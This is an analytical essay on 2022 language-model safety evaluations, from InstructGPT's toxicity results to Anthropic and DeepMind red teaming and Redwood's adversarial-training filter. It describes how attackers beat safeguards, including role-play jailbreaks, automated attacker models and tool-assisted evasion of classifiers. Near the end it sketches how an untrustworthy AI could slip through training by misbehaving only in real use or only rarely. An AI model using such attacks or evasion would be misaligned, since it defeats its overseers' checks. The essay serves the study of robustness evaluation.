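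Xu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a smaller chatbot to reply in a chosen style. On the conventional test, which used Reddit conversations, asking for a calm style reduced flagged replies from 16.1% to 3.8%. But the calm style gave no protection under attack, where 60.0% of the chatbot's replies were acceptable, compared with 62.2% for a version with no set style.

Filters helped much more. An ordinary classifier that replaced offensive replies with a change of subject raised the share of BlenderBot's replies that were acceptable from 55% to 87%. A classifier also trained on the attack conversations raised it to 94%. This second classifier interrupted ordinary conversations only 0.3% of the time, and people found the filtered chatbot about as engaging as the original.

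The 94% comes from replaying attacks that workers had originally aimed at several existing chatbots. Nobody in this comparison was trying to beat the filter, which had been trained on other conversations from the same collection. Xu and colleagues sensibly used fixed conversations so that the comparison would not depend on which workers happened to attack each system. But a static attack set could show only how well the filter handled new examples of known attacks.

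### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's researchers cited this work. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors, called labelers, wrote example answers and ranked the outputs of different models. OpenAI trained a preference model on the rankings and then used RLHF to produce InstructGPT.

The main test was how often labelers preferred one model's output to another's. Ouyang and colleagues took the test prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the same-sized GPT-3 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to a GPT-3 with 175 billion. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences.

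This is strong evidence that InstructGPT was more useful to OpenAI's customers at the time. Most of those customers had come from a waitlist that began with the contacts of OpenAI's employees, and the researchers acknowledged that these customers did not represent everyone who might use a language model. No one had selected the customers' prompts for being likely to produce harm.

A preference rate is also a poor measure of rare harms. If one prompt in 1,000 leads to a dangerous answer, fixing every such answer can change the overall preference rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the three-point margin of error on the 85% figure. In the final evaluation, the researchers told labelers to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness over helpfulness, but this could affect the result only where those qualities conflicted.

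Earlier in the project, labelers had also marked outputs as "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this label because it required too much guesswork about how people would use the text. The same offensive paragraph could hurt someone if a public chatbot produced it, but help a researcher train a toxicity detector. Labelers could not see the final use, especially since the prompts came from a web page where customers tried out the models rather than from finished products.

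The researchers replaced the general label with narrower questions. They asked, for example, whether an output contained sexual or violent content, denigrated a protected group, gave harmful advice, or was inappropriate for a customer assistant. InstructGPT produced fewer outputs that were inappropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3 did. The other harms were too rare among customers' prompts to show statistically significant differences between the models.

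That outcome was predictable from the sample size. The test set had about 3,200 prompts. Suppose labelers graded all of them, and a certain harm occurred once per 1,000 prompts with GPT-3 and half as often with InstructGPT. They would expect about three cases from GPT-3 and one or two from InstructGPT, a difference that could easily be chance. To learn more about such harms, OpenAI would have needed either a far larger sample or prompts chosen to provoke them.

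One of the paper's other tests, TruthfulQA, did include adversarial questions. Its makers had chosen some of its 817 questions because GPT-3 answered them wrongly. InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. Because the selection made this comparison unfair to GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues also checked the questions that had not been selected this way, and InstructGPT still did better, by a slightly smaller margin. They reported both results, so they were evidently aware of the difference between ordinary and adversarial questions.

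### Three versions of the toxicity test

For toxicity, Ouyang and colleagues used 5,000 of the RealToxicityPrompts, spread roughly evenly over the toxicity scale. This made the test harder, because the sample had a higher proportion of toxic prompts than the original mix. But they also made it easier by generating one continuation of each prompt, with randomness switched off, and averaging the Perspective scores. They dropped the maximum over 25 samples, which was the part of the original test closest to a worst case.

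They ran the test in three versions. The model received the half-sentence alone, with an instruction to finish it politely and respectfully, or with an instruction to use language that was as biased and offensive as possible. The table gives the mean scores for the largest models, including one trained on the labelers' example answers but not with RLHF.

| Instruction | GPT-3 | Example answers only | InstructGPT | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
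|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.231 | 0.211 | 0.234 | 1% higher |
| Be respectful | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 | 16% lower |
| Be offensive | 0.285 | 0.256 | 0.400 | 40% higher |

According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful. The number of toxic outputs need not fall by the same proportion as the mean score. Labelers who rated outputs for 1,729 of the prompts also found InstructGPT less toxic than GPT-3 with the respectful instruction and about as toxic without it.

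The results make sense for a model that had learned to follow instructions. GPT-3's toxicity score barely changed when the instruction asked for respectful text, and rose only modestly when it asked for offensive text. InstructGPT followed both instructions. Among the medium-sized models, with 6 billion parameters, InstructGPT scored 0.512 when asked for offensive text and GPT-3 scored 0.261. The model trained only on example answers was less toxic than GPT-3 in all three versions, so InstructGPT's increased toxicity on request seems to have come from the RLHF stage.

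In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) said in its opening lines, without qualification, that the new models were "less toxic" than GPT-3. The toxicity scores OpenAI printed, 0.233 and 0.196, came from the respectful version. The claim also appeared in the headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text generating models*, though the site attributed it to OpenAI. The first row of the table would have supported a claim of no change, and the third a claim that the new model was 40% more toxic than its predecessor.

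The row for the respectful version describes ordinary use if businesses that build products on the model typically add their own standing instruction to be polite. Such instructions were uncommon in OpenAI's data. Of the preference-model training prompts that labelers annotated for explicit safety constraints, only 0.4% contained one. Businesses may have added more of them in finished products, which OpenAI did not sample.

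An average over all use would depend on how often people give each instruction. InstructGPT's mean toxicity score was 0.037 lower than GPT-3's when the instruction asked for respect, 0.115 higher when it asked for offence, and nearly the same without an instruction. If we leave out use without an instruction, InstructGPT has the lower average only if requests for respect outnumber requests for offence by more than about three to one. A security engineer would ignore these proportions, because an attacker can choose to ask for offence. By that standard GPT-3 did better, with a mean score of 0.285 against InstructGPT's 0.400.

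GPT-3 wrote less offensive text on request largely because it was bad at following requests, so this result does not show that it was safer in any deep sense. A user who persisted, or who began with a toxic half-sentence, could get toxic text from it too. The third instruction was also a single fixed sentence, so even the figure of 0.400 does not measure what a person could have obtained from either model by trying many different requests.

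The respectful instruction did not improve every result. Two tests of social bias measured how strongly a model preferred one of two sentences that differed in, say, the gender of a pronoun. A model with no preference would be completely uncertain between them. InstructGPT was about as uncertain as GPT-3 when given no instruction, but less uncertain than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, which counts as more bias on these tests. Neither condition put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on both toxicity and bias.

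### A model that OpenAI had not trained to refuse

Ouyang and colleagues were open about most of this. In their summary of results, they described the improvement in toxicity as small and said it applied when the model was instructed to be respectful. They reported in the results section that the advantage vanished without that instruction, and that InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be. In discussing limitations, they wrote that the models were neither fully aligned nor fully safe, and that perhaps the greatest limitation was that the models usually followed a user's instruction even when this could lead to harm.

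The researchers illustrated the point with a question about how to shoplift without getting caught. GPT-3 produced a list of loosely related questions, while InstructGPT offered practical advice. The example shows how the same training could make a model both more helpful and easier to misuse, but because the researchers chose it to show the problem, it does not indicate how often such answers occurred.

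OpenAI chose not to train InstructGPT to refuse requests. During training, it told labelers to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. Teaching the model to refuse would have meant deciding which requests were unacceptable in which products. The researchers also worried that a model trained to refuse might turn down innocent requests. They planned to explore refusals in later versions and thought customers might need to be able to adjust what the model refused.

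A worst-case test of InstructGPT's refusals would therefore have been rather pointless, because a plain request was usually enough to get a harmful answer without a jailbreak. Testers could still have searched for the most harmful answers the model was able to give. This would have shown how harmful an answer a malicious user could get, which neither the preference rate nor the mean toxicity score measured.

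The paper proposed a search of this kind as future work. Labelers could look for the model's worst behaviour, label what they found, and add it to the training data. The researchers cited Dinan and colleagues as the example to follow. They also suggested that developers could maximise the preference model's score subject to a limit on the number of harmful outputs, instead of only maximising the score. That would stop many slightly better ordinary answers from making up for a few dangerous ones, although developers would still have to find the dangerous answers to count them.

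OpenAI could also control access to InstructGPT, which customers used through the company's servers. Ouyang and colleagues noted that this arrangement allows a provider to restrict what customers build, limit how many requests they send, monitor for misuse and cut off offenders. These controls might stop some attackers whom the model itself would have helped. The toxicity and preference tests covered only the model, so they provided no evidence about how well the controls worked.

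OpenAI had already made InstructGPT the default model for its customers by the time the paper appeared in March 2022. GPT-3, the alternative, did not reliably refuse harmful requests either, and labelers liked it much less. The change was probably an improvement for most customers, but it gave anyone who wanted harmful text a more capable assistant. OpenAI had published some evidence of this in the third row of its toxicity results.

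## Anthropic's 2022 assistant, tested by averages and then by attackers

Anthropic, an AI company that former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, trained its early assistants to refuse harmful requests, which OpenAI had chosen not to do with InstructGPT. In 2022 its researchers published two papers on these assistants. In the first, they mostly compared average behaviour. For the second, they paid 324 people to try to make the assistants misbehave, and found that a safety measure that had done well on an earlier test made no clear difference.

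### A prompt that lowered toxicity scores

Anthropic's first safety measure was a long prompt, which required no human feedback. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed this "HHH prompt" before every conversation to make the assistant helpful, honest and harmless. It contained 14 invented exchanges between a person and a polite, accurate assistant. A language model tends to continue in the style of the text before it, so it kept responding like that assistant. None of the exchanges showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request.

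Askell and colleagues took 1,000 sentence openings from RealToxicityPrompts, half of them toxic, and had a program score the toxicity of the models' continuations. They reported the mean score, whereas Gehman and colleagues had designed the test around the highest score in 25 attempts. Without the HHH prompt, larger models wrote more toxic text. The prompt reduced toxicity, and when the openings were toxic, it helped larger models more than smaller ones. Askell and colleagues found this encouraging but warned that automated toxicity scores have known faults. They planned to test the assistant against adversaries once they had a version that worked reasonably well.

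### Red teaming as a source of training data

For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gave crowdworkers two kinds of task. In one, workers asked the assistant for help and picked the better of two replies at each turn. In the other, they red teamed it, trying to provoke harmful replies and picking the more harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on both sets of choices, then used RLHF to raise the scores this model gave the assistant's replies.

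Anthropic therefore had people attacking its models from an early stage, but this first paper used their attacks mainly as training data. The main dataset contained about 44,000 red-team comparisons and 96,000 helpfulness comparisons. Later in the project, the researchers retrained the assistant roughly every week and had workers talk to the newest versions. A security team could have used the same routine to attack each new version, but the weekly rounds collected only helpfulness comparisons, 22,000 in total.

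Harmlessness was also easy to learn in a shallow way. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good score on a red-team request, so the model mainly had to recognise which requests were harmful. Some early versions were too cautious and recommended therapy to anyone who expressed even slight displeasure. The researchers partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. A model that has learned to recognise the harmful requests workers usually make may still miss others.

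### Scoring harmlessness by comparison

To compare two models, Bai and colleagues had workers chat with both at once and recorded whose reply they preferred at each turn. They converted the results into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. If model A has $\Delta$ more points than model B, A should win this share of comparisons:

$$P(A\text{ wins})=\frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of the time. Workers found it far easier to red team an assistant trained only to be helpful than one trained to be both helpful and harmless.

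Like the preference rate that OpenAI had reported for InstructGPT, an Elo score is based on how often a model wins and doesn't measure how badly it loses. The score is also relative, so two models could have the same score whether both gave dangerous advice in every conversation or neither ever did.

The paper's static tests of harmlessness mostly checked the preference model rather than the assistant. On about 200 comparisons handwritten by Anthropic's researchers, covering honesty and helpfulness as well as harm, the preference model chose the intended answer 86% of the time, while people averaged 75%. It also gave lower scores to replies in the Bot-Adversarial Dialogue collection that people had labelled harmful. These results meant that the preference model gave a sensible training signal on familiar kinds of text. It was still easy to fool with unfamiliar text, and scored a fluent but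 inaccurate account of American presidential elections much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The researchers concluded that it was not robust to adversaries.

Even the paper's sample conversations show typical behaviour. For each question in its largest collections of samples, the researchers generated 17 replies, ranked them with the preference model and printed the median one, so that readers would not suspect them of choosing the best. The median reply gives a fair picture of what the assistant usually said, but someone testing the assistant's security would have wanted to see the lowest-ranked one.

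The training also aimed at an average, since RLHF adjusted the assistant to raise its expected preference score, minus a small penalty for drifting too far from the original model. If an ordinary reply scores 2 and a terrible one scores −6, changing one reply in 1,000 from ordinary to terrible lowers the average by 0.008. Raising the other 999 by 0.01 each more than makes up for it. Bai and colleagues wrote that there was no good reason to use the raw score as the reward, and a footnote added that punishing bad behaviour more heavily might improve the worst outputs. They kept the raw score because it was simple and earlier work had used it.

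Anthropic's researchers wrote in their limitations section that they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" of their models. They said that even if the models were helpful, honest and harmless on average, a clear next step would be to find and remove bad behaviour in the worst case. They also worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface", leaving harmful tendencies that could emerge in subtler contexts. An average over familiar contexts would be a poor test for such tendencies.

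### 324 people and 38,961 attacks

Later in 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) described Anthropic's red teaming in detail. It compared four types of model, each in sizes of 2.7 billion, 13 billion and 52 billion parameters.

| Type of model | How it worked | Attacks on the 52-billion version |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | A language model with one example conversation in front of it | 1,414 |
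| Prompted | The same model with the 14 conversations of the HHH prompt, or a copy trained to act as if it had them | 17,739 |
| Rejection sampling | The prompted model wrote 16 replies and a preference model kept the two least harmful | 1,273 |
| RLHF | The prompted model, trained further to raise its preference score | 3,081 |

The large prompted model received the most attacks because the researchers used those conversations to train the preference model. Workers then made new attacks on the models built using it. This was a harder test than Xu and colleagues had given their chatbot filter, which they tested only on recorded conversations.

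Each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack, then chatted with the assistant, usually for one to four turns. At each turn the assistant offered two replies and the worker continued from the more harmful one, which gave two chances per turn to catch a bad reply. Afterward the worker rated the attack's success from 0 to 4. The researchers assigned models at random and did not tell workers which one they had. On average, workers reported success in about 35% of their attacks.

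The researchers also wanted a measure that did not depend on the workers' own opinions. They ran every assistant reply through the preference model, which gave lower scores to more harmful replies, and kept the lowest score in each conversation. If $h_{it}$ is the score of the assistant's $t$-th reply in attack $i$, the average minimum harmlessness over $n$ attacks is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{t}\ h_{it}$$

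The minimum is useful because an assistant can help at first and refuse later. Ganguli and colleagues published conversations in which the rejection-sampling and RLHF models did this. Scoring only the final reply would have counted these conversations as safe.

But the formula then averages these minimum scores over all attacks. Suppose five attacks on one model have minimum scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −6, and five attacks on another all have a minimum of 0.4. Both models average 0.4, though only the first produced something terrible. In practice, the researchers got similar results whether they used the minimum or the mean within each conversation, which is unsurprising when most conversations had so few turns.

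The average also covered attackers of very different ability, and about 50 workers made some 80% of the attacks. The researchers checked whether these differences had distorted their comparison of models, and the main results held. For a worst-case estimate, the most skilled workers would have mattered most, because they are the best guide to what a determined attacker could do.

Ganguli and colleagues avoided some of the problem by plotting all the minimum scores as well as their average. Rejection sampling and RLHF improved the average, but many conversations remained in the lower tails of both distributions, where the most harmful ones lie. A reader who saw only the averages could have concluded that these methods had dealt with most of the harm. The scores do not measure how dangerous the worst conversations were, because a preference model's units have no fixed relation to damage in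 the world.

### The same prompt under attack

The HHH prompt had reduced toxicity on the static test, most of all in large models given toxic half-sentences. But it made no clear difference when workers attacked the models. They rated their attacks about equally successful against the prompted and plain models, and the minimum harmlessness scores were also similar. At the largest size, the plain model scored as slightly less harmful than the prompted one.

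The result surprised Ganguli and colleagues, who suggested that the fixed half-sentences might be less adversarial than conversations with people trying to cause trouble. That is plausible, but the two tests also used different comparison models. The plain model in the red-team experiment was given one example conversation, so it may have had some of the benefit of the longer prompt. In the toxicity test, the comparison models had no prompt.

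The tests also covered different kinds of harm. A toxicity program detects rude and hateful language, but many workers asked for help with lying, cheating or violence, which an assistant can give politely. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, requests for non-violent unethical behaviour were among the five most common kinds and succeeded relatively often.

The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of having a live attacker from the effect of looking for other harms. Either way, a developer who relied on the toxicity scores would have overestimated how well the prompt would hold up against hostile users.

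### Did larger models resist better?

Measured by minimum harmlessness score, RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three types showed no trend. The workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size for any type. Workers had the most trouble attacking the rejection-sampling models, although Ganguli and colleagues noted that these tended to stay harmless by being evasive. The largest RLHF model matched the largest rejection-sampling model on the harmlessness score.

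The researchers had trained the RLHF models to get high scores from preference models of the same kind as the one that graded them. Some of the improvement with size could therefore mean that larger models were better at getting high scores from such preference models. Bai and colleagues had studied this problem by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They used one for RLHF and kept the other as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed early in training but diverged after about 150,000 samples, with the preference model used for training giving the higher scores.

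The workers' ratings avoid this problem but are noisy. Ganguli and colleagues had three other people review each of 1,000 conversations and compared their ratings with the original worker's. Agreement was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the amount expected by chance. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original attackers' ratings. With so much disagreement about what counts as a success, a real but modest trend could easily go unnoticed.

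Low agreement between raters is a bigger problem for a worst-case test than for an average. Individual raters' errors partly cancel out over thousands of conversations, but a claim about the worst conversation may depend on a few people's judgement. Some of the most serious requests were also the hardest to grade. Workers asked for instructions for making bombs and methamphetamine, and the researchers did not know whether the workers could tell a usable answer from nonsense. The researchers suggested bringing in outside organisations with the relevant expertise.

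### Attacks missing from the data

Anthropic paid most of the workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they could earn more by working faster. Some used templates, asking repeatedly for an insulting word about a group and changing the group and the word's first letter each time. These attacks took little thought and increased the total number of attacks but tested little that was new. A criminal who wants a particular piece of information has no such reason to rush from one attempt to the next.

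The researchers also tested the RLHF model informally themselves, and found that it would produce harmful and offensive text if they asked it to play a malevolent character. None of these "role-play attacks", as they called them, appeared in the dataset they released, even though workers had attacked the largest RLHF model 3,081 times.

If the 3,081 attempts were independent, that absence implies, by the rough $3/n$ rule, that role play probably made up less than 0.1% of what such workers would try. This estimate doesn't measure how often role play would succeed, and the researchers already knew that it could. A developer with only the dataset would have had no evidence of this weakness, and one person who thought of role play could have used it repeatedly.

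No one asked the models for malicious code either, although Anthropic had trained them partly on Python code. Ganguli and colleagues had kept their instructions open-ended to encourage creativity, and were unsure how much more guidance would have been best.

### A language model as the attacker

Another way to get more attacks is to have a program write them. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested a chatbot that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had made by prompting Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model. A second copy of Gopher wrote the questions, and a classifier judged whether the chatbot's replies were offensive.

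When the researchers asked the attacking model for a list of questions, it wrote half a million, and 3.7% of them led to offensive replies. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that provoked such replies. The most aggressive version drew offensive replies more than 40% of the time. The chatbot was the same in both tests, so the tenfold increase came entirely from the choice of questions.

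This method offers a way to move gradually from an average to a worst case. Let $p$ be the distribution of questions that the attacking model writes, $p_0$ the distribution it started from, and $r(x)$ the reward for question $x$. In simplified form, the training maximised

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[r(x)]-\alpha\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_0)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $p$ has moved from $p_0$. If $\alpha$ is close to 1, the attacking model has to keep writing questions much like its original ones, and its success rate stays close to their average. If $\alpha$ is 0, its best strategy is to ask only the most damaging question it can find.

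Perez and colleagues tried values from 0.3 to 0.4. At 0.4, the questions were about as varied and effective as those people had written for Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. At 0.3, the attacking model relied on a single trick, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", typically asking what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The 40% success rate was therefore strong evidence of one weakness, which developers might fix quite easily, but it showed little about how many others existed.

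The classifier also limited the search, because it could miss offensive replies, and one trained to detect hate speech would not flag false information. The researchers presented the method as an addition to human testing, and the two found different faults. Of the 100 phrases most closely associated with offensive replies in their test, 37 did not occur in the human-written collection.

Perez and colleagues warned that "Adversaries only need one attack to succeed". They also listed some advantages for the developer, who can test a model before anyone else has access to it and send it far more questions than a company would allow an ordinary customer. Bai and colleagues said this method might help with the worst-case testing they had not done.

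### Sparrow and the 8% figure

DeepMind's next chatbot, Sparrow, could search the web and had 23 written rules, such as not making threats and not giving financial advice. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) gave each participant one rule, asked them to make Sparrow break it, and then had them judge whether they had succeeded. Sparrow broke the rule in 8% of these conversations, much less often than a version with only a prompt.

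This is an absolute rate, unlike an Elo score, so it can be used to estimate the chance that repeated attempts will succeed. If each conversation had an independent 8% chance of success, a person who held ten conversations would have a 57% chance of succeeding at least once. The real chance would depend on how much the person learned from each failure and how hard the rule was to break.

The effect of training differed considerably between rules. It did not reduce violations of the rules against stereotypes, insults, microaggressions, medical advice and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues thought one reason was that Sparrow often found web pages that seemed to support a medical answer or a stereotype. They had also collected less training data for these rules, out of concern for the workers' well-being.

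An average over rules can hide such weak points. If 14 of the 18 rules failed 2% of the time and the other four failed 29% of the time, the average would be 8%, but someone trying to break one of the four weak rules would succeed 29% of the time. Glaese and colleagues dealt with this by publishing results for each rule, which are more useful to a security engineer than the 8% in their summary.

In a separate experiment with about 1,000 conversations, participants were also more likely to get the model to break a rule when told to target it than when told to look for any kind of harm. The difference was especially large for financial advice, which few people with the open-ended instructions tried, even though it was on their list of examples. Raters agreed more often about whether a conversation broke a specific rule than about whether it was harmful in general. But at least 19 of the open-ended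 conversations revealed harms that none of the rules covered.

One of the Sparrow experiments also bears on whether preference scores measure safety. When the researchers trained a version only to give replies that people preferred, people liked it much more than the original model, but it broke more rules under attack. Adding adversarial conversations to the training and rewarding the model for following the rules each reduced the violations, and doing both reduced them most.

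### How far the attackers could adapt

The tests differed in how much an attacker could learn about the model and use against it.

| Test | Source of the attacks | What the attacker could respond to | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity test by Askell and colleagues | Sentences from web pages | Nothing | Mean toxicity |
| Red teaming by Ganguli and colleagues | Crowdworkers | Earlier replies in the conversation | Self-rated success and average minimum harmlessness |
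| Automated attacks by Perez and colleagues | A language model trained on its successes | Replies to many earlier questions | Share of replies that were offensive |
| Rule-breaking test by Glaese and colleagues | Paid participants with one rule each | Earlier replies in the conversation | Share of conversations that broke the rule |

Anthropic's workers could reword a request after a refusal, so their attacks were adaptive in a limited sense. But they did not know which model they were facing, and they typically chose a new topic for each of the five conversations in a set. A worker who found a weakness in the RLHF model had no reliable way to return to that model and develop the attack. DeepMind's participants had a clearer target but also rotated between models.

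Perez and colleagues' automated attacker adapted most thoroughly, because it learned in training what worked against one particular chatbot. But that chatbot had no safety training and relied on its prompt, so the most adaptive attacker faced one of the weakest defences. Sparrow and Anthropic's RLHF models, by contrast, faced people who had a few turns each.

All these attackers worked from the models' replies, without using gradients or other internal information. Ganguli and colleagues set aside attacks that a program learns by optimisation as different from their own, since such attacks often look like gibberish. Perez and colleagues wanted natural questions that real users might ask, but they pointed out that developers have full access to their own models and encouraged developers to use that access in future tests.

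## Redwood Research's attempt at near-perfect reliability, 2022

Anthropic's researchers had left worst-case behaviour as a next step. Redwood Research, a new nonprofit laboratory, made it the focus of an early project. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes the laboratory's attempt to build a text filter that would block every sentence of a certain kind, whatever the input. The final filter did no better on an ordinary test than the one they had started with, but attackers needed about twice as long to beat it. Later in 2022 the researchers wrote that their first announcement had been too positive.

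### A filter for fan fiction

Redwood's system took three sentences of fan fiction and had to add a fourth in which no one was injured. A language model, the generator, wrote candidate sentences. A smaller model, the classifier, estimated the probability that each candidate contained an injury. If the estimate was above a threshold, the system discarded the candidate and tried again, up to 100 times.

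Ziegler and colleagues used injuries as a stand-in for catastrophes. They wanted methods for future AI systems that could do catastrophic harm with a single action, so a good average would not be enough. They assumed that people could recognise a catastrophe if they looked closely at an output, but could not look at every output after release. A company might pay people to check tens of thousands of outputs during training, but not hundreds of millions afterwards.

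The researchers chose injuries because people without special training can usually recognise them, but the definition still became complicated. A sentence counted if, on its most natural reading, it introduced an injury at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, or revealed that an earlier one was worse than it had seemed. Illness and death counted too. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, the instructions ran to eight pages and specified that wounds to vampires counted but wounds to zombies did not.

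The researchers also measured whether filtering made the stories worse by asking people to compare filtered sentences with unfiltered ones. A 50% preference rate would mean that filtering did not reduce quality. They then made the threshold as strict as they could without losing much quality. The final classifier rejected any sentence it gave more than a 0.18% chance of describing an injury. It rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences, yet people still preferred the filtered sentence 49.4% of the time.

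Daniel Ziegler, who led the project, agreed with Filan in the podcast interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that storytelling makes it easier for a system to be cautious. A story can go in many acceptable directions, so the system loses little by discarding some of them. It has much less room for caution when a question has only one good answer.

### Three rounds of attacks

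The researchers trained a baseline classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts. They then collected attacks in three rounds and retrained the classifier after each.

In the first round, contractors wrote excerpts by hand, watching the classifier's score until they got an injury past it. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased their examples, and people checked which paraphrases still contained an injury; only about a fifth did. In the third, contractors rewrote existing injurious excerpts with a search tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The rounds added 1,492, 12,514 and 4,904 training examples, respectively. To make the comparison fair, the researchers removed one ordinary excerpt for each attack example they added.

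Redwood measured robustness in two ways, because it did not expect to eliminate every failure and knew that very low failure rates are hard to measure. One measure was the share of injuries a classifier missed in a set of attack examples. This share depends heavily on which classifier the attackers were trying to fool. Every classifier missed all the examples aimed at it, because the tool accepted only successful attacks. Later classifiers missed fewer of the examples aimed at other classifiers than earlier ones did. Examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones nearly as often, so its remaining weaknesses were mostly old ones that the training had failed to remove.

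The other measure was the average time a person needed to find a new failure. Contractors attacked a different classifier each day, without knowing which it was, and clocked in and out. Other people checked that each successful excerpt contained an injury. The researchers divided the total time spent on a classifier by the number of successes against it. Unlike a score on old attack examples, this number reflects how quickly people can find failures when they are free to adapt their attacks to the classifier.

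### Two misses out of 2,447

For the ordinary test, the researchers collected 100,033 new excerpts and had at least two people label each one. They found injuries in 2,447. The table compares the baseline with the final classifier and gives 95% intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Baseline | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries missed on the ordinary test | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Estimated injuries per million filtered sentences | 30 (0 to 70) | 22 (0 to 56) |
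| Minutes to find a failure with the tool | 13 (12 to 14) | 26 (24 to 29) |
| Minutes to find a failure without the tool | 20 (16 to 24) | 44 (31 to 67) |

The second row is not a simple count of misses. In the middle of a sword fight, most continuations injure someone, so the system may have to draw 20 sentences before it accepts one. Each draw gives the classifier another chance to make a mistake. Ziegler and colleagues therefore gave more weight to such prompts. Let $A$ be the test excerpts that the classifier accepted, $c_i$ be 1 if excerpt $i$ contains an injury and 0 if it does not, and $p_i$ be the share of 100 fresh continuations of the same prompt that the classifier accepts. The estimated failure rate is

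$$\hat F=\frac{\sum_{i\in A} c_i/p_i}{\sum_{i\in A} 1/p_i}$$

This estimate is very uncertain because it is based on so few misses. The researchers warned that even the table's wide intervals were probably too narrow, since one unseen failure on a heavily weighted prompt could raise the rate a lot.

About 2.4% of the unfiltered excerpts contained injuries, or 24,000 per million. The baseline filter cut this to an estimated 30 per million before any attack training, in large part because of its strict threshold. The three rounds of attacks made no measurable further difference, but the test was too small to show whether they helped on ordinary stories. They could have had no effect, or they could have halved the true miss rate, which would only have lowered the expected number of misses from about two to one.

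Attackers found far more failures. Across four classifiers, they produced more than 1,300 excerpts that people confirmed as injurious, enough for the researchers to measure a doubling in search time quite precisely. Without the tool, search time rose by a factor of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.5.

Ziegler told Filan that the two kinds of test loosely match two ways an untrustworthy AI system could get through training. It could wait for some unusual input that showed it was in real use, which is the sort of input attackers look for. Or it could misbehave at random, so rarely that testers would probably miss it. Redwood's attack test provides little evidence about the second possibility.

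### What 26 minutes buys

At the baseline's estimated rate, a tester sampling at random would have to read about 33,000 filtered sentences to find one injury. At ten seconds a sentence, that would take more than 90 hours, compared with 13 minutes for a contractor with the tool.

The two methods do not find the same failures, however. Contractors could write the fourth sentence themselves, including sentences the generator would almost never produce. Ziegler defended this choice partly by arguing that a generator trying to get something past the filter could also write unlikely sentences. But this choice means the 13-minute figure does not estimate how quickly an ordinary reader would come across an injury.

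Doubling the search time made less difference to a persistent attacker than it might seem. If successes come at a steady average rate, and the mean time to find one is $T$, the chance of at least one success within time $t$ is

$$1-e^{-t/T}$$

An attacker with the tool and an hour would have about a 99% chance of beating the baseline and a 90% chance of beating the final classifier. For a system that must never fail, that is a small improvement for three rounds of attacks. The improvement would matter more if developers could easily keep doubling the time an attacker needs, but one doubling is no evidence that they can.

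The time needed to fool a classifier also depends on what counts as a success. Contractors mostly found borderline cases. For each classifier, one researcher rated the severity of ten of their excerpts without knowing which classifier the excerpts had fooled. The most severe excerpt that fooled the baseline made it plain that a character had lost a hand, while the most severe one that fooled the final classifier only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But when a researcher used the same tool to look for something more serious, it took about an hour to find an excerpt that got past the filter and described a man's heart exploding and killing him instantly. The 26-minute average is therefore hard to interpret, because it counts failures of any severity.

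Some of the borderline cases came from a labelling mistake. The researchers normally let labellers answer "Unsure", but that option was left out of the ordinary test because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, and the researchers then removed it from the attack test for consistency. Many doubtful excerpts were therefore labelled as injuries. Labellers disagreed about 10.2% of the attack examples, compared with 0.4% of the ordinary ones.

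The project required a lot of human labour. More than 100 people labelled excerpts, though 25 of them did over 95% of the labelling. Training the four classifiers took 100 runs of 12 hours, each on a single graphics processor, a modest amount of computing even in 2022. The researchers tried to automate the attacks by training a language model to write them, as Perez and colleagues had done at DeepMind. The model's excerpts lacked variety, and many were harmless but wrongly flagged by a classifier. No program could reliably detect injuries in the excerpts, so a person had to check each attack.

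### The researchers change their assessment

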